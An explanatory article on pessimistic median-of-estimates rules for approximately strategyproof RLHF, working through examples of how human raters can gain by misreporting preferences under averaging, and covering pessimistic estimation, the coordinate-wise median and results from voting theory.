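# Pessimistic median-of-estimates rules for approximately strategyproof RLHF

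## Several raters, one policy, and the incentive to misreport

A pessimistic median-of-estimates rule is a method for training one AI model on several people's preferences so that none of them can gain much by answering falsely. It is designed for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard technique for adjusting a language model to people's judgements of its output. It borrows from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for collective decisions among people who may lie. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) introduced the rule as Pessimistic Median of MLEs in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The paper proves theorems about idealised raters and contains no experiments.

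### From comparisons to a policy

In RLHF, a person called a rater sees a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. From many such marks, a reward model learns a function that gives every response a numerical score. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns each prompt either a response or a probability for each possible response. Kleine Buening and colleagues study the offline version, in which each of k raters gets a fixed list of n comparisons and controls only the answers on that list.

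Standard practice is to pool all raters' answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this assumes raters are interchangeable and that disagreement between them is noise around a shared truth. For some projects, this is roughly what the designers want. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model tuned with RLHF, its researchers set out to align the model to their own preferences. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), they wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and treated less than 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft ground for rejecting a rater. Those raters were standing in for the researchers. The incentive problem is sharpest when raters speak for themselves and the designers want them to. Kleine Buening and colleagues address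 this case, assuming that the raters represent the population whose preferences the model should follow.

To analyze lying precisely, the theory describes what each rater i wants with a reward parameter θᵢ, a vector of d weights, one for each measurable feature of a response. The rater's reward for a response is the inner product of the weights and features, which is the sum of each weight times its matching feature. Suppose there are only two features, how detailed a response is and how cautious it is. A rater with weights (4, −1) strongly likes detail and mildly dislikes caution.

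In a language model, the features don't have such clear names. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that they usually come from a pre-trained model with its last layer removed. Their theory holds the features fixed for simplicity, although InstructGPT continued to train them. The assumption of linear rewards is weaker than it sounds. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that the reward has to be linear only in the chosen features, so a richer list of features can represent a preference that is nonlinear in the raw attributes. However, adding features increases d, which weakens the guarantees for the median rule.

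Raters also answer with some inconsistency. The usual description of this is the Bradley-Terry model, under which a rater prefers response a to response b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of a − reward of b))).

When two responses have equal rewards, the rater picks each half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, the rater picks the better response about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Larger weights therefore make a rater's choices more consistent, so the learner can estimate how strongly raters feel from their choices without asking them directly.

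A rater of this kind judges a policy only by its feature vector z, the features of its responses averaged over prompts. Because rewards are linear, rater i's utility from the policy is the inner product ⟨θᵢ, z⟩. Social welfare is the average of the k utilities, and a policy's suboptimality is its shortfall from the highest social welfare that any available policy achieves. By linearity, social welfare equals the inner product of z with the average weight vector. A learner who knew everybody's true weights could therefore average them and pick the policy that maximizes this inner product. That is optimal by construction when raters are honest, and *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) develops a cautious version for estimated weights, explicitly assuming that nobody answers strategically.

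### How exaggeration pays

In one example, three raters have weights (4, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, 1), and a policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1. The weights average to (2/3, 2/3). Both entries are positive, so the best policy for the average rater sets both features to 1. Rater 2 gets −1 + 2 = 1 from this policy and would prefer less detail.

Suppose rater 2 instead answers as though their weights were (−10, 2). The average becomes (−7/3, 2/3), so the weight on the first feature turns negative and the learner picks (−1, 1). Rater 2's utility, measured by their true weights, rises from 1 to 3.

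| Rater | True weights | Utility at (1, 1), all honest | Utility at (−1, 1), after rater 2's false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, −1) | 3 | −5 |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Average | (2/3, 2/3) | 4/3 | 0 |

Two of the three raters prefer the second policy, but welfare falls because rater 1 loses more than the other two gain together.

This lie is easy to tell because rater 2 really does prefer less detail and only has to feign certainty about it. Between two responses one unit apart in detail and otherwise alike, an honest rater 2 would choose the less detailed one 73% of the time, while the false report means choosing it almost always. A less extreme lie would also work, since any first weight below −3 flips the average, and a weight of −3 corresponds to choosing the less detailed response a little over 95% of the time.

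Requiring that no weight vector θᵢ be longer than some bound B, as the theory does, doesn't help much either. Suppose the bound is just loose enough to admit rater 1's honest report of (4, −1). Then it also admits (−4, 1), which has the same length. If rater 2 reports (−4, 1), the average is (−1/3, 1/3) and the policy is again (−1, 1).

Other ways of combining the raters fail too. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes the utility of the worst-off rater. Rater 1 has weights (1, 0) and rater 2 has (1/2, 1/2); response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). With honest reports the method picks a, which gives each rater 1/2, because b would give rater 2 only 3/8. Now suppose rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, to which they are actually indifferent, and reports (1, −1). Response a then appears to give rater 1 nothing,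 so the method picks b, and rater 1 gets 3/4.

Ordinary pooled RLHF is also vulnerable to misreporting. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted reward model, pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers the response to a random alternative. Under the Borda voting rule, a voter can hurt their favourite's strongest rival by ranking it below options they know to be worse.

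How much damage can one such rater do? In the table welfare dropped from 4/3 to 0, but rater 2 at least had a real grievance about detail. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worse case, in which one rater exaggerates a feature that nobody values and almost all welfare disappears. It is easiest to follow with numbers put in. Let there be eleven raters, three features, and a cap of 10 on the length of a weight vector. Ten raters have weights (1, 0, 0), so they value only the first feature. Rater 1 has (0, 1, 0) and values only the second. All eleven have a true weight of zero on the third. The learner can choose between two responses:

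- Response a has features of about (0.9999, 0, 0). It gives ten raters nearly 1 each and rater 1 nothing.
- Response b has features of about (0, 0.01, 0.99995). It gives rater 1 a utility of 0.01 and everyone else nothing.

If everyone answers honestly, the averaging learner chooses a. But rater 1 can answer as though their weights were (0, 0, 10). The reported utilities then add up to 9.9995 for b and 9.999 for a, so the learner switches to b. Rater 1 gains one hundredth of a unit, and ten people lose nearly a whole unit each. The misreport works because b has both the worthless third feature and the small amount of the second feature that rater 1 wants.

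Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as an average, but their proof sums the utilities. Dividing by the number of raters doesn't change the fraction of welfare destroyed (about 99.9% with these numbers), but it shrinks the absolute loss. Average welfare falls from about 0.91 to 0.001, while the sum falls from about 10 to 0.01. The example also depends on the honest majority having weak preferences relative to the cap. Ten raters with a weight of 1 each have no more combined influence than one rater who claims a weight of 10. If each of the ten also had a weight of 10, one false report could not outweigh them.

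### What a safe rule would have to guarantee

A rule is strategyproof if truthful answers are at least as good for each rater as any others, whatever the other raters do. In symbols, write D*ᵢ for the answers that rater i gives under their true weights, D̃ᵢ for answers under some false weights, D₋ᵢ for everybody else's answers, and uᵢ for rater i's true utility from the policy that the rule returns. Strategyproofness requires, for every rater, every false weight vector and every D₋ᵢ,

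E[uᵢ(D*ᵢ, D₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(D̃ᵢ, D₋ᵢ)].

The expectation is over the randomness in rater i's own answers. A rule is ε-strategyproof if the inequality holds after subtracting ε from the right-hand side, so that no rater can gain more than ε by answering falsely. The gain is measured in units of reward, so whether a given ε is small depends on how much the available policies differ in reward for that rater.

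Under this definition, honesty must remain a rater's best choice even if all the other raters lie. The definition covers only one kind of lie, in which a rater picks a false weight vector and then answers as the Bradley-Terry model prescribes for someone with those weights. It excludes a rater who first draws honest answers and then flips selected ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues excluded this case deliberately to keep manipulation separate from noise correction, which may be all that such a rater is doing. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same notion of strategyproofness in a simpler setting, where raters report their weight vectors directly and the learner has nothing to estimate.

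Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any exactly strategyproof learner achieves at most 1/k of the best attainable welfare. The median rule therefore needs the extra assumption that policies can raise or lower each feature independently of the others.

The median rule is meant for self-interested raters, each of whom controls all of their own answers and wants a particular outcome. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which an attacker corrupts a limited fraction of the whole dataset in any way, whatever the motive. The median rule also involves no payments, whereas *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) uses them to make truthful reports worthwhile. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*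 (2026) proposes a scheme that runs over many rounds and gives truthful workers more long-term influence or payment.

### The rule in four steps

Pessimistic Median of MLEs keeps the raters' data apart until late in the process.

1. Fit each rater separately. From rater i's n answers alone, the learner computes the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the weight vector under which the Bradley-Terry model makes those answers most probable.
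2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weight vectors that remain plausible given that rater's answers. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that the comparisons probed often and wide in directions that they hardly touched. If the rater lied, it surrounds the false weights.
3. Take medians. Choose one vector from every rater's confidence set and form their coordinate-wise median: the middle value of the k weights on the first feature, then the middle value on the second, and so on through all d. Doing this for every possible choice of vectors yields a whole set of candidate medians.
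4. Optimize the worst case. Score each policy by the lowest value of ⟨θ, z⟩ that any candidate median θ gives it, and return the policy with the highest score.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration, since a middle value does not move when an extreme one becomes more extreme. Worst-case scoring, known in the literature as pessimism, has an older purpose unrelated to lying. It matters even with a single honest rater, when the median is just that rater's own vector.

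## One honest rater: acting on a pessimistic estimate

With a single honest rater, Pessimistic Median of MLEs reduces to the pessimistic MLE, which Zhu and colleagues had already proposed. Its worst-case scoring comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has to find a good policy using only a fixed dataset.

### Why greedy choices go wrong

A greedy rule chooses the action with the highest estimated reward, but the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate this with a bandit problem, in which each of several actions has a fixed average reward that the learner observes only with noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, an average of N observations has a standard deviation of 1/√N, so an action that appears only once in the data can look much better than it is.

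Suppose one good action has a true reward of 0.5 and appears 100 times in the data, while twenty useless actions have a true reward of 0 and appear once each. A greedy learner picks a useless action more than 99% of the time, because at least one of the twenty single observations almost always comes out above 0.5. If the learner instead subtracts three standard deviations from each estimate before comparing them, the good action's estimate falls by 0.3 and each useless action's by 3, and the learner picks a useless action less than 2% of the time.

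Jin and colleagues generalize this result to problems with many steps. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error, the learner's loss depends only on how uncertain the estimates are along the optimal policy. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) expresses this as a rate. In a bandit where the best action makes up a fraction 1/C of N observations, the penalized rule loses at most about √(C/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, however rarely the other actions appear. When the best action makes up more than half of the data, copying the most frequent action can do better than pessimism, because its loss shrinks exponentially in N.

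### From answers to a confidence set

In RLHF the learner never observes a reward, only which of two responses the rater chose. For comparison j, let xⱼ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. Let sⱼ be 1 if the rater chose the first response and −1 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the rater's actual choice is σ(sⱼ⟨θ, xⱼ⟩), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The MLE, written θ̂, is the weight vector of length at most B that minimizes the average of

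−log σ(sⱼ⟨θ, xⱼ⟩)

over the n comparisons.

How far θ̂ may be from the true weights depends on which pairs the rater saw. Zhu and colleagues summarize the pairs in a matrix of feature differences,

Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)/n,

and measure an error v in the weights by √(vᵀΣv). This is the root-mean-square of ⟨v, xⱼ⟩, or roughly how much the error changes the predicted reward differences on the pairs that the rater compared. If no pair ever differed in caution, an error in the weight on caution has length zero by this measure, and no number of such comparisons would expose it.

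With probability at least 1 − δ, the error θ̂ − θ has a length of at most about

(1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1/4 that depends on how lopsided the rater's choices can be. The bound leaves out a fixed multiplier whose value the theory doesn't specify. The proof compares two properties of the function that the MLE minimizes. At the true weights its slope is pure noise, of size about √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Its curvature is at least γ in every direction, relative to Σ. A small slope and a strong curvature together mean that the minimum can't be far away.

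The weight vectors within this distance of θ̂ form the confidence set, an ellipsoid. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the ellipsoid's width if the mix of pairs stays the same. In practice the learner adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, which keeps the ellipsoid bounded in directions that no comparison measured.

For a policy with feature vector z, the worst value over the ellipsoid has a closed form,

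⟨θ̂, z⟩ − (radius) · √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z),

where the radius is the bound on the error above. The first term is the greedy score, and the second is a penalty that grows when z points in a direction that the comparisons rarely probed.

### An example with intervals

The calculation is easier to follow with a separate interval for each weight instead of an ellipsoid. Suppose the estimated weights are (0.8, 0.1), with half-widths of 0.2 and 0.4, so the first weight lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and the second between −0.3 and 0.5. A policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1.

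The greedy policy is (1, 1), since both estimates are positive. In the worst case it earns 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Setting the second feature to −1 is worse, with a guarantee of only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The pessimistic policy is (1, 0), which guarantees 0.6. It uses the feature the rater clearly likes and sets to 0 the one the rater may like or dislike.

| True weights | Greedy policy (1, 1) | Pessimistic policy (1, 0) | Best possible |
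|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

A learner that acts pessimistically does somewhat worse when its original estimate was right, and worse still when that estimate was too low, but its worst-case outcome is better.

"Leaving a feature alone" here means setting it to zero, which may not be a natural default. Zhu and colleagues therefore allow the learner to subtract a reference vector from all features before computing the penalty. Suppose the only two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first feature, so without a reference vector the penalty can become enormous, even though that feature is the same in both responses and so can't affect the choice. Subtracting (1, 0) removes the problem. As a rule of thumb, they suggest subtracting the most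 common feature vector in the data.

### When more data do not rescue the greedy policy

One might hope that the greedy policy catches up as comparisons accumulate. Zhu and colleagues construct a case where it doesn't. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and there are four possible responses:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| b | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| c | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
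| d | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The rater compares b with c once and a with b in the other n − 1 comparisons. Since a and b differ only in the second feature, the learner learns about the first feature only from the comparison of b with c. In that comparison, the rater picks the worse response, b, about 27% of the time. When that happens and n is large, the MLE puts a positive weight on the first feature, and the greedy policy chooses a or b, losing at least one unit of reward compared with d. More comparisons of a with b don't change this, and the expected loss of the greedy policy stays above 0.1 for every n greater than 1.

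The pessimistic policy avoids this mistake as long as the confidence set contains the true weights. No response can then score above its true reward, so a and b both score below zero, while c, which has no features, scores exactly zero. The learner therefore picks c or d and loses at most 0.1. As n grows, the weight on the second feature becomes certain enough for d to score above zero, and the loss disappears. Zhu and colleagues simulated this case 100 times at each of several sample sizes between 10 and 500. The pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero, while the greedy policy still performed poorly even though the MLE was converging in the Σ-based measure.

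This dataset is deliberately extreme. If the rater had compared b with c in a fixed share of the pairs, the greedy policy would also have found d eventually. The case for pessimism depends on the data covering some features badly, which is hard to rule out when a model has thousands of features.

### Why covering the best policy is enough

In the four-response example, the data said almost nothing about a, b or the first feature, and the pessimistic learner still did well. The reason is a short argument that splits the loss into three parts. Write J for a policy's true value, Ĵ for its pessimistic score, π* for the optimal policy and π̂ for the policy that the learner picks. Then

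J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest pessimistic score. The last bracket is also at most zero if the true weights lie in the confidence set, because the worst-case value over that set can't exceed the true value. That leaves the first bracket, the amount by which the optimal policy's pessimistic score falls below its true value. It is at most twice the radius times √(z\*ᵀΣ⁻¹z\*), where z\* is the feature vector of π\*.

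For a greedy learner, the last bracket is the harmful term. It equals the amount by which the learner overestimates the value of the policy it chose, and greedy selection favors policies whose value is overestimated.

The quantity √(z\*ᵀΣ⁻¹z\*) is the optimal-policy coverage. Despite the name, a large value means the comparisons give little information about the optimal policy. In the example it stays close to 1 for d as n grows, whereas the same quantity for a grows like √n and cancels the shrinking radius. The argument also works with any policy in place of π\*, so the learner does nearly as well as every policy the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

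Coverage of one policy is enough here because the rater is honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can gain by lying, but that limit depends on uniform coverage, meaning coverage of every available policy.

### The price of lopsided choices

The constant γ in the radius can matter more than anything else in the bound. Let L be the greatest length of any response's feature vector. As no weight vector is longer than B, every reward lies between −LB and LB. Zhu and colleagues state their result with

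γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)).

This is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference of LB. Where the curve is steep, we can estimate the size of a difference quite well from the rater's answers. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 increases the probability that the rater chooses the higher-reward option by 23 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 6 increases that probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%, which takes many more comparisons to detect.

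For a fixed target loss, the number of comparisons required grows as 1/γ², which is about 26 when LB = 1 and about 22,600 when LB = 5. These figures look too low. Two rewards at opposite ends of the range differ by 2LB, so the proof uses 2LB in place of LB, which raises the factors to about 91 and 485 million.

The guarantee requires these numbers, but fewer comparisons may be enough for a typical dataset. The proof treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as the bounds permit, and close calls carry much more information. Still, a theorem that requires hundreds of millions of comparisons from one person offers little practical assurance, and the median rule needs a separate dataset from every rater.

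### Pessimism in language models

The ellipsoid requires fixed features and linear rewards. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a full neural network. They suggest that the common practice of penalizing the language model for moving far from its starting point serves a similar purpose, by keeping the model close to responses that the data cover.

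A more explicit substitute is to train several models and distrust whatever they disagree about. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies this to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into equal parts and trains one version of the model on each. After adjusting the versions to a common scale, it weights each response by the lowest probability any version assigns to it, so a response that only one version favours ends up with a low probability.

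Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons between responses from many language models. They then measured how often the trained models beat the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark. Plain DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then got markedly worse, while PEPO's win rate rose and levelled off. At each method's best point, PEPO won 76.1% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier pessimistic variants of DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

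Two or three versions were enough. Adding more hurt the 7-billion-parameter models because each version had less data. The experiments used a faster approximation that combines the versions word by word, while the theorem covers the exact rule with finite lists of prompts and responses. As in the linear case, the theorem's bound depends on coverage of a single policy and grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that this growth is unavoidable for offline methods. PEPO treats all comparisons as coming from one source, so it addresses estimation error, not disagreement between raters.

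### Several honest raters

Zhong and colleagues extend pessimism to raters who disagree by giving each rater a separate confidence set. In the version that maximizes average welfare, the learner scores a policy by its lowest average utility across all combinations of plausible weight vectors, one per rater. Each rater's worst case is independent of the others', so this score equals the average of the individual pessimistic scores.

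Suppose a second rater joins the one in the interval example, with estimated weights (−0.2, 0.9) and half-widths (0.1, 0.2). The average weights are (0.3, 0.5) and the average half-widths are (0.15, 0.3). Both average weights are now certain to be positive, so the pessimistic policy changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The new rater's clear liking for the second feature outweighs the uncertainty about whether the first rater likes it. Because this rule averages the raters' estimates, it is as open to exaggeration as plain averaging.

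Zhong and colleagues also reduce the amount of data that each rater has to supply. They assume that all the weight vectors lie in a common subspace of r dimensions, with r much smaller than d, and estimate this subspace from everybody's answers together. In the squared radius, the term d/n then becomes roughly

(r² + d r² log(d)/k)/n.

With 1,000 features, 1,000 raters and r = 3, the numerator falls from 1,000 to about 71, ignoring constants and a small term for the confidence level. The policy's loss still depends on the rater whose comparisons cover the optimal policy worst.

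In a simulation with 24 raters in three clusters, 24 features and r = 3, the joint method came closer to the best achievable welfare than separate fits did at every sample size. Methods that pooled all answers into one reward model stayed far below the best achievable welfare however much data they had. The main comparison used Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the raters' utilities, instead of their average utility. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism, because the separate fits lacked both the shared subspace and the confidence sets.

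Estimating raters' weights in a shared subspace saves data, but it lets one rater's lies affect the estimates of everyone else's weights. Pessimistic Median of MLEs gives up that saving and fits each rater separately, so a false report can change only the liar's own estimate before the learner takes the median.

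## Several raters whose rewards are known: the coordinate-wise median

It is easiest to see how the median limits the effect of a false report when there is no estimation error. Suppose each rater gives the learner a weight vector directly. The rater may still lie, but the learner sees the report without noise, as it would after unlimited comparisons that cover every feature. Each confidence set is then a single point, so pessimism has no effect. The rule takes the coordinate-wise median μ of the k reported vectors and picks the policy with the highest ⟨μ, z⟩.

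### The median on a line

Suppose three people have to agree on one length for a chatbot's answers, and their ideal lengths are 100, 200 and 600 words. The average is 300 words, and the person who wants 600 can raise it by asking for 1,000. The median is 200 words, and asking for 1,000 doesn't change it. That person can move the median only by asking for fewer than 200 words, which lowers it. Similarly, the person who wants 100 can only raise it, and the person who wants 200 already has their ideal.

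The median is therefore strategyproof whenever preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has an ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that ask only for ideal points, treat all voters alike and never pick an outcome that everybody would agree to change. He showed that the strategyproof ones all take the median of the real ballots and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters. For example, adding two fixed ballots at zero words changes the result for the three people above from their median to their minimum, 100 words. Requiring truthfulness reduces accuracy. For a linear prediction with d coefficients, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, put the loss at a factor of d + 1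 in squared error.

However, a reward weight is not an ideal point. A rater with a weight of 4 on detail wants a detailed policy, and a median weight of 1 or 100 serves them as well as 4 would if it leads to the same policy. Moulin's reasoning therefore carries over only if there is a simple link between the median weights and the policy.

### One majority vote per feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues provide the link by assuming that the feature vectors of the available policies fill a hyperrectangle, a rectangle in any number of dimensions. Under this box assumption, each feature has a lowest and a highest level, and every combination of levels within these ranges belongs to some policy. The earlier example with detail and caution relied on this assumption, since a policy there could set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1.

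With a box, the level of one feature places no limit on the level of another. The score ⟨μ, z⟩ is the sum of μⱼzⱼ over all features j, so the learner can maximize each term separately. The best level is 1 where the median weight μⱼ is positive and −1 where it is negative, regardless of its size. If μⱼ is zero, every level of that feature gives the same score, and a fixed tie-break rule chooses one.

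Suppose k is odd and no rater reports a weight of zero. Then the median weight on a feature is positive exactly when more than half of the raters report a positive weight, so the rule is a majority vote on each feature, in which every rater votes for more of it or less of it.

This vote is strategyproof, meaning that reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for every rater. We can see why by considering one rater and one feature, with the reports of the other k − 1 raters, an even number, held fixed.

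- If the others do not split evenly, at least (k + 1)/2 of them are on the same side. They are a majority by themselves, and the rater's report changes nothing.
- If the others split evenly, the rater's sign decides. With a true weight of θ, an honest report earns |θ| on this feature, and a report with the wrong sign earns −|θ|.

A rater therefore never gains by misreporting one feature, and sometimes loses 2|θ|. The rater's utility is a sum with one term per feature, and a report on one feature affects only that feature's term, so misreporting several features never helps either. Kleine Buening and colleagues reach the same conclusion through two lemmas on the sign of the median.

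Exaggerating a weight has no effect here because only its sign counts. Rater 2's report of (−10, 2), which changed the result under averaging in the earlier example, has the same signs as the true weights (−1, 2), so rater 2's votes are the same. The learner would get the same result by collecting only the d signs from each rater.

When the number of raters is even, the usual median averages the two middle values, which again lets a rater benefit from exaggerating. If two raters have weights 1 and −2 on a feature, the median is −0.5, and the first rater can raise it to 0.5 by reporting 3. The learner can prevent this by taking the lower of the two middle values, so that it increases a feature only if more than half of the raters want it increased.

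Strategyproofness also protects only against lies by one rater at a time. Suppose three raters have weights (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). Two of the three want less of each feature, so the policy is (−1, −1, −1), and every rater gets a reward of −1. They would all prefer (1, 1, 1), which gives each of them a reward of 1. Raters 1 and 2 can do better still by trading votes, with each reporting a positive weight on the other's favourite feature. The policy then becomes (1, 1, −1), so both of them get 3 and rater 3 gets −5.

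### The price of ignoring intensity

In the running example, the raters have weights (4, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, 1). The median of 4, −1 and −1 is −1, and the median of −1, 2 and 1 is 1, so the policy is (−1, 1). Welfare is 0, compared with 4/3 at the optimum.

Rater 2 obtained this same policy from the averaging rule by lying. Under the median, rater 2 gets it by reporting honestly, because two of the three raters want less detail and the median does not account for rater 1 caring about detail twice as much as the other two combined. The welfare loss grows with the strength of rater 1's preference. If rater 1's weight on detail were 40, the optimal policy would have a welfare of about 13.3 and the median policy a welfare of −12. How often such cases arise depends on how skewed the population is.

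Any other strategyproof rule must also ignore intensity if it always sets each feature to one of its two extremes and can reach every combination of extremes. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, proved that such a rule must give each feature a fixed list of winning coalitions. The rule sets the feature to its upper extreme exactly when the raters who want more of it form one of these coalitions. In majority voting, every group of more than half the raters wins. Their theorem covers separable preferences, under which adding something a voter likes always improves the outcome for that voter. Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, state the same result for additive preferences, the kind that linear rewards produce.

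A rule that may also pick intermediate levels has more freedom. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when each rater in effect receives their favourite outcome from a menu that depends only on the other raters' reports. In a majority vote on one feature, the menu has one item if the other votes already decide the outcome and two if they are evenly split. If the menu has a curved edge, the ratio between a rater's weights can affect which outcome they receive. For instance, the learner could rescale every reported vector to length 1 and use the average of the rescaled vectors as the policy's feature vector. Each rater then controls an equal share of the average and does best by reporting the true direction of their weights.

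| Rule, with honest reports | Policy | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (not strategyproof) | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (−1, 1) | −5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of rescaled vectors | (−0.06, 0.45) | −0.70 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The rescaling rule beats the median on these three raters, but it can fail to pick an outcome that all raters want. If everybody has weights (1, 1), they all want (1, 1), but the rule picks (0.71, 0.71). Nobody knows the best compromise in general. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that explicitly describing all strategyproof rules for people who maximize expected utility is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a finite list of outcomes.

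### When features cannot move separately

When the achievable feature vectors don't form a box, a rater can gain by misreporting under the median rule. Take the two responses from the MaxMin-RLHF example, a with features (1/2, 1/2) and b with features (3/4, 0), and suppose that every available policy is a mixture of them, so more of the first feature means less of the second. Let the three raters' weights be (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0, −1).

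| Weights used | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true weights, (1, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Median of honest reports, (0.5, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Median after rater 1 reports (1, 0.2) | 0.35 | 0.375 |

If every rater reports honestly, the learner picks a. If rater 1 reports (1, 0.2) instead, the median becomes (0.5, 0.2), the learner picks b, and rater 1 gains 0.05.

Rater 1 kept both signs and only halved a weight. On a box this would have had no effect. Here the learner has to trade one feature against the other, and it picks b exactly when the first median weight is more than twice the second, so misreporting the size of a weight can change the outcome. In this case the lie raises average welfare, from about 0.317 at a to 0.375 at b. Rater 3 also prefers b, so a majority vote between the two responses would have chosen it without any lie.

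The 2005 paper by Barberà and colleagues contains a similar case from committee voting. Three voters can choose object x, object y or neither, but not both, and an object needs all three votes. Voters 2 and 3 vote for y. Voter 1 likes x best among the feasible options but prefers y to nothing. If voter 1 votes for x, no object passes, so voter 1 does better by voting for y. The paper shows that strategyproof rules can decide separately on blocks of objects when any feasible choice in one block can be combined with any feasible choice in the others. Decisions within a block must be coordinated. For RLHF, this suggests voting separately on groups of features when the groups vary independently of one another, and deciding jointly within each group.

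In the worst case, a policy cannot set any feature independently of the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues use such a case to prove their 1/k limit on strategyproof learners. They give every response its own feature, which is 1 for that response and 0 for all others. A policy can then raise one feature only by lowering others, and the raters' weights can express any ranking of the responses. This is ordinary voting, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof rule with three or more possible outcomes must always follow one fixed voter.

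Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite worth 1 to them, share a second choice worth just under 1, and value everything else at almost nothing. If one rater is the dictator, that rater's favourite gives the group an average of about 0.1, while the shared second choice would give nearly 1. The proof extends to learners that randomize.

### How plausible is the box for a language model?

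Real language models probably violate the assumption badly. A policy's feature vector is an average over prompts, so it can reach the highest level of every feature at once only if every prompt has a single response that is highest on all features. The same is true of every other corner of the box, each with its own combination of highs and lows. With 20 features there are about a million corners, and every prompt needs a suitable response for each. If the features include both detail and brevity, some of these responses would have to be both as detailed and as brief as possible. The last layer of a language model has thousands of features, and nobody chose them to be independent. A short list of attributes that a writer can vary freely, such as tone and formatting, comes closer to satisfying the assumption.

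The usual penalty for moving far from the starting model can let a rater gain by misreporting, even when there is only one feature. Suppose three raters have weights 1, 2 and 3, and the learner maximizes μz − 2z², where μ is the median report and 2z² represents the penalty. The best level is z = μ/4. With honest reports the median is 2, the level is 0.5, and the middle rater gets a reward of 1. If the middle rater reports 3, the level rises to 0.75 and the reward to 1.5. The median still limits the gain, because no report from this rater can lift it above the next rater's 3. The proof of exact strategyproofness requires a learner that goes all the way to the edge of the box. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted classes of policies to future work.

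### Voting on queries

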